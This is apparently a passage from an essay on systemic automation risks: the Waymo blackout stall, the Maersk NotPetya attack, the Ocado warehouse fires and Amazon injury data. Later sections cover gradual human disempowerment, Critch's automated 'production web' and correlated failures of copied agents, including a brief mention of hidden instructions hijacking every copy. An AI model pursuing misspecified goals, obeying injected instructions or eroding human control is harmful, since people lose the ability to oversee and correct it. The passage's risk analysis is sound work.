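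The operator can reduce warnings by limiting review to irreversible actions. A shop can reverse a mistaken price change, but it cannot recall a customer's address once a stranger has read it. Chan and colleagues proposed rollback systems for mistakes of the first kind. Deciding which actions are reversible takes knowledge of the business. If a company lets a general-purpose agent make that decision, or change the agent's own permissions, it is again relying on the agent's goals to keep the agent within bounds.

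## Where accidents, dependence and loss of human control build up

Testing one delivery robot thoroughly won't show a hospital what happens when a hundred of them lose their network connection at once. Some risks depend on the arrangement as a whole, including what the machines all rely on, whether people can get in when something goes wrong, and how people have to behave around the machines. Over decades, these risks may also depend on how much say people keep in institutions that no longer need their work.

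### Many machines that depend on the same thing

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure hit about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride, several in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

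Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes a car first requested confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests and that staff fell behind. In some cases the delays added to the congestion.

Suppose ten staff each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total, and 100 requests arrive in a normal hour. If cars get into difficulty independently of each other, the staff will almost never receive even 160 requests in an hour. But a blackout causes the same problem for every car. If it raises requests to 700 an hour, the queue grows by 100 cars an hour. After two hours, 200 cars are stopped in the street, and the last of them will wait 20 minutes.

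Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted cellular networks. Remote staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for staff who handle each car separately. Human drivers faced the same dark traffic lights but did not have to wait for a support center to respond.

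Waymo then began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when the service was new. The change leaves more decisions to the software, so the cars depend less on remote staff. Waymo cut back human approval because it had become a bottleneck, much as Gwern had predicted companies would.

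Container terminals suffered a shared failure in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to shut down several systems to contain it. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, the attack affected 17 terminals in Maersk's port division. Cargo handling stopped or slowed severely at ports including Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Nhava Sheva in India.

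The terminals still had their cranes but could not get at their booking data. Containers look alike from outside, so without those records staff cannot tell which ship a container belongs on or whether a truck driver may take it away. As BTW Media explains, a terminal can be unable to do business at its gates even when its equipment is intact. Maersk estimated that the disruption reduced its profits by $250 million to $300 million.

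Maersk nearly lost its backups as well. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that about 150 servers held the records that controlled access to the company's network. They constantly copied changes to one another so that any one could replace another. The malware wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The copies would have protected Maersk against losing a few servers, but this attack reached every server that was online.

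Andy Powell, Maersk's chief information security officer, later said that no company could stop every attack. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* quotes him as saying, "What you have to develop is your ability to respond". In a port, responding depends partly on people who can keep some cargo moving without the usual systems, and automation leaves fewer of them.

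### Buildings that only machines can enter

Ocado, a British online grocer, stores food in dense grids, and robots travel across the top to pick customers' orders. Its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, had two grids about 120 meters long, 80 meters wide and 6 meters high. People were not supposed to enter them. The grids needed no aisles because the robots reached the goods from above. In a traditional warehouse, the aisles for forklift trucks also separate the racks and give firefighters a way in.

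At 1:41 a.m. on February 5, 2019, an electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019). The detection system failed to give early warning, and an engineer noticed the fire at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire began.

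By then the fire was deep inside the grid, where firefighters could not reach it. They tried foam, high-pressure water and ordinary hoses over four days, but the building was a total loss. The authority's *Presentation* (2019), a follow-up that September, concluded that the firefighters could not have changed the outcome, given how the fire had developed. The fire cost Ocado £100 million, and the company planned to cut 400 jobs, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

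More intelligent robots would not have prevented the electrical fault. InternetRetailing's *Ocado reveals robot battery charger caused Andover warehouse fire* reported that Ocado found a type of charging unit used only at Andover had set fire to a robot's plastic lid. Ocado removed the lids, installed smoke detectors closer to the robots and planned to put heat sensors in the grid.

On July 16, 2021, another fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in southeast London. Ocado Group concluded that three robots had collided on the grid, according to its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). While its crews were still at work, the London Fire Brigade had called the cause unclear, according to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021). Around 800 staff left the building before the brigade arrived, and nobody was hurt. The fire damaged less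 than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later.

Ocado credited fire-control measures, many of which it had introduced after a safety review in 2019. Two fires with different causes can't prove that these measures explain the different outcomes, but the sprinklers worked at Erith, whereas staff at Andover had switched theirs off at a critical time. Packing the grid tightly, like propping open a hospital's fire doors, made the robots' task easier and firefighting harder, so the designers had to find other ways to control a fire.

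### Working at the robots' pace

Most of Amazon's robots keep people out of the storage area, but people still pick items at its edge. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) studied the relationship between robotics and injuries, using yearly records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020. Robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, and 77% more non-severe ones.

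The effect on total injuries depends on how common severe and non-severe injuries were beforehand. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 6 severe and 3 non-severe injuries a year for every 100 workers. Applying the study's percentages gives 3.6 severe and 5.3 non-severe, so the total only falls from 9 to 8.9. If the warehouse had started with more non-severe injuries, its total would have risen.

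To find out whether a faster pace was partly responsible, Burtch and colleagues looked at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. Let D be the number of sprains and strains minus the number of other injuries, such as cuts and fractures. In simplified form, they estimated

(D at robotic sites − D at other sites) in busy periods − the same difference in ordinary periods.

The researchers found that sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at other sites when work was busiest, as we would expect if pace were causing them. Comparing these increases cancels out the effect of anything that makes robotic sites more dangerous all year, or busy periods more dangerous everywhere.

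George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" but described much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many picks. Walking between shelves had given workers a break from picking, and Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026), a Polish news report, notes that some of these pauses disappear when the shelves come to the worker.

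Part of the shift may come from how injuries are classified. If an employer gives someone with a strained back light duties instead of time off, the injury is recorded as non-severe rather than severe. Robotic sites may have had more light work to offer, but that would not easily explain the pattern in busy periods.

Amazon rejects the claim that its pace of work injures people. In response to a Senate HELP Committee report that accused it of putting speed ahead of safety, Amazon said that between 2019 and 2023 it had sped up deliveries while cutting its US rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than first aid) by 28% and its rate of injuries causing lost time by 75%. It also cited a Washington State judge, who ruled that regulators had not shown its pace of work to be hazardous.

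These two percentages are compatible with what Burtch and colleagues found. If injuries causing lost time made up more than about 37% of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2019, other recordable injuries must have become more frequent, because the total fell by only 28%. The figures cover the whole US network, so they cannot isolate the effect of robots.

Comparisons of injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots conflict. In 2020 the investigative outlet Reveal found injury rates 50% higher at warehouses with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), which cautioned that this was only a correlation. Amazon's figures for 2022, reported by GeekWire, show 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries at robotic sites. Amazon may have made its robotic sites safer by then, or the robotic and non-robotic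 sites may have differed in other ways.

Greenwood has said that most automation of the past century took dangerous tasks away from workers, whereas these robots work close to people. He also said that "the robot has the ability to dictate the pace of work" (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). But managers decide how fast the shelves arrive, so they could slow the shelves down or rotate workers between tasks while keeping the robots.

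### Streets remade for cars

Adjusting to machines can also become a legal duty. Before cars, people in American cities walked, traded and played in the street. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how they lost that use of the street. By the early 1920s cars were killing thousands of pedestrians a year, many of them children, and much of the public blamed the drivers. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device in every car limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

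The car industry and its allies argued that pedestrians should keep out of the way instead. "Jay" was slang for a country person who did not know how to behave in a city, and motor clubs popularized "jaywalker" as an insult for anyone who crossed the street wherever they liked. Los Angeles introduced strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and other cities copied them. Driving fast through a city therefore required both the asphalt in Autor's example and pedestrians who stayed off it.

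Once fast traffic filled the streets, keeping pedestrians out of it probably saved lives. But Norton's history shows that cities could also have limited the speed of cars, and that companies with a commercial interest helped to decide against it. The law is easier to change back than the layout of towns. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, but the state's homes, shops and schools are still as far apart as they were when planners expected everyone to drive.

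Floridi illustrated the general danger in 2011 with an imaginary married couple. One partner, who stands for the machines, does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and intolerant of mistakes. The other is adaptable but increasingly lazy and dependent. The marriage works only because the couple arrange it around the stubborn partner. Floridi worried that people would adjust to machines in the same way, because that was the easiest and sometimes the only way to make things work.

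Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, extended this worry from people's surroundings to their habits of thought. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), they argue that some environments train people to behave like simple machines. One of their main examples is the online contract. Almost everyone clicks to accept the pages of terms without reading them, because reading takes a long time and nobody can negotiate. They suggest reversing Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, and asking when a person becomes indistinguishable from a machine.

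Some of the warehouse workers in the posts described "zoning out" during repetitive work, which fits this account. The larger argument depends on such habits carrying over into the rest of people's lives, which is much harder to establish.

More capable machines would ease the problem Floridi described, because they can do more of the adjusting. A worker who can give a robot instructions in ordinary language does not have to learn its codes. But such machines could worsen the problem Frischmann and Selinger described, because a person who lets an agent read and accept contracts has even less reason to think about what they say.

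### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people, not only because people vote and make other deliberate choices. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI can fill these roles at lower cost, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if nobody intends to neglect them.

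Dockworkers have the kind of influence that is at stake. The union on the US East Coast could win limits on automation because ships could not unload without its members. A strike would not stop the cranes at a terminal that needed no dockworkers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human control in one institution to spread to others. A company that makes large profits with few workers can use some of the money to lobby for weaker rules. A government that taxes such companies depends less on its citizens' wages. Political scientists have studied a milder version of this in countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and so need taxpayers' consent less. AI-produced media may also influence what citizens ask for. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future this way, even without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system that tries to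 seize power.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described the economic part of this process in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his main story, companies start by automating some management tasks, and their competitors have to do the same to keep up. Eventually some companies run with no people. They trade increasingly with one another, because automated partners respond faster, and form what Critch calls the "production web". The companies are very good at producing and growing, but no one has made them preserve everything people need. They gradually use up resources that matter more to people than to machines, such as farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, and people can no longer stop them.

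Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of which agents carry it out. If a regulator closed one of the automated companies, or its owners chose to slow down, competitors would take over its orders. Testing each company's systems separately would therefore miss the problem, just as testing each of the hospital's robots separately would miss a planner that reserved all the elevators.

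Both arguments depend on machines being able to do nearly all the work, though not on a single powerful agent. Restructuring environments for simple machines has so far left people to handle the cases those machines can't. Warehouses still need pickers and technicians, and Waymo still needs remote staff. These jobs give people some influence, and general-purpose agents are the machines most likely to take over those jobs. People could therefore lose control more easily through restructuring combined with general-purpose agents than through restructuring alone.

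### Would owners and voters keep control?

People can keep political power after losing economic importance. Retired people vote, own property and get governments to protect their pensions, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. These examples are less reassuring about a world in which hardly anyone's work is needed, because today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived.

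In Critch's story, competition could keep companies from protecting the air even if their AI systems were aligned with their owners. The owners need oxygen too, so aligned systems would warn them, and the owners could order a change. But a company that paid to protect the air while its rivals did not would have higher costs and might lose its customers.

Governments have solved problems of this kind before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so that no company lost business by giving them up. Critch's ending therefore requires governments to fail as well, and the economic story is much less convincing without a reason for that failure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments might fail because they have less and less need to please citizens.

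The historical record gives the argument little direct support. Many countries extended the vote in the same century that factories adopted steam and electricity. A defender can reasonably reply that those machines still needed operators, so workers could bargain or strike, and that machines able to do all the work would be different. But that reply makes the argument a forecast about conditions that have not yet existed.

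Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have over each kind of institution, so that people can notice a decline while they can still reverse it. Waymo's response to the blackout shows why each step toward such a decline could be hard to object to. Removing a confirmation request that leaves cars standing in traffic is sensible, but it also leaves slightly fewer decisions to people.

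### Copies of the same agent

General-purpose agents can also fail together, because companies in many industries can use the same model. Suppose 1,000 workplaces use 1,000 different systems, and each system fails independently on one day in a hundred. About ten workplaces have a failure on an average day, and 50 failures in one day almost never happen. If all 1,000 instead use copies of one agent, and every failure comes from a flaw the copies share, the average is still ten a day, but all the workplaces fail together on one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days. When they all fail, no workplace can take over another's work, and the people trying to repair the damage may be relying on the same agent.

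Narrow machines can also have this problem when they depend on the same staff or infrastructure. Waymo's cars shared a remote staff, and Maersk's terminals shared a computer network. An automated port, a warehouse and a taxi fleet may seem separate but still rely on the same power grid or cloud provider. General-purpose agents can become another dependency they all share.

An agent's flexibility partly makes up for this. Singh and colleagues found that a general model can often work around a change that would defeat a fixed script. A better general model might also have crossed San Francisco's dark junctions without asking for help. Copies of the same agent may therefore fail less often than narrow machines when conditions change, but they are more likely to fail at the same time.

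The failures may also be more harmful. A simple robot usually stops when it meets something unexpected, which can block a street or corridor, whereas a flawed agent may carry on working. A hidden instruction that hijacks one copy of an agent will probably work on the others, and if the developer specified a goal badly, every copy pursues the wrong goal. An update can correct all the copies at once, as Waymo's fleet-wide changes were meant to do, but a faulty update can reach them just as quickly.

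Companies can reduce these risks by using more than one model, trying each update on a few copies first, and making sure people can still do the essential work by hand. These precautions cost money all year but are useful only on the rare day when the main system fails, so a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to drop them. A hospital that wanted this protection would have to keep paying porters who know the way from the pharmacy to the wards, even if robots made nearly all the deliveries.
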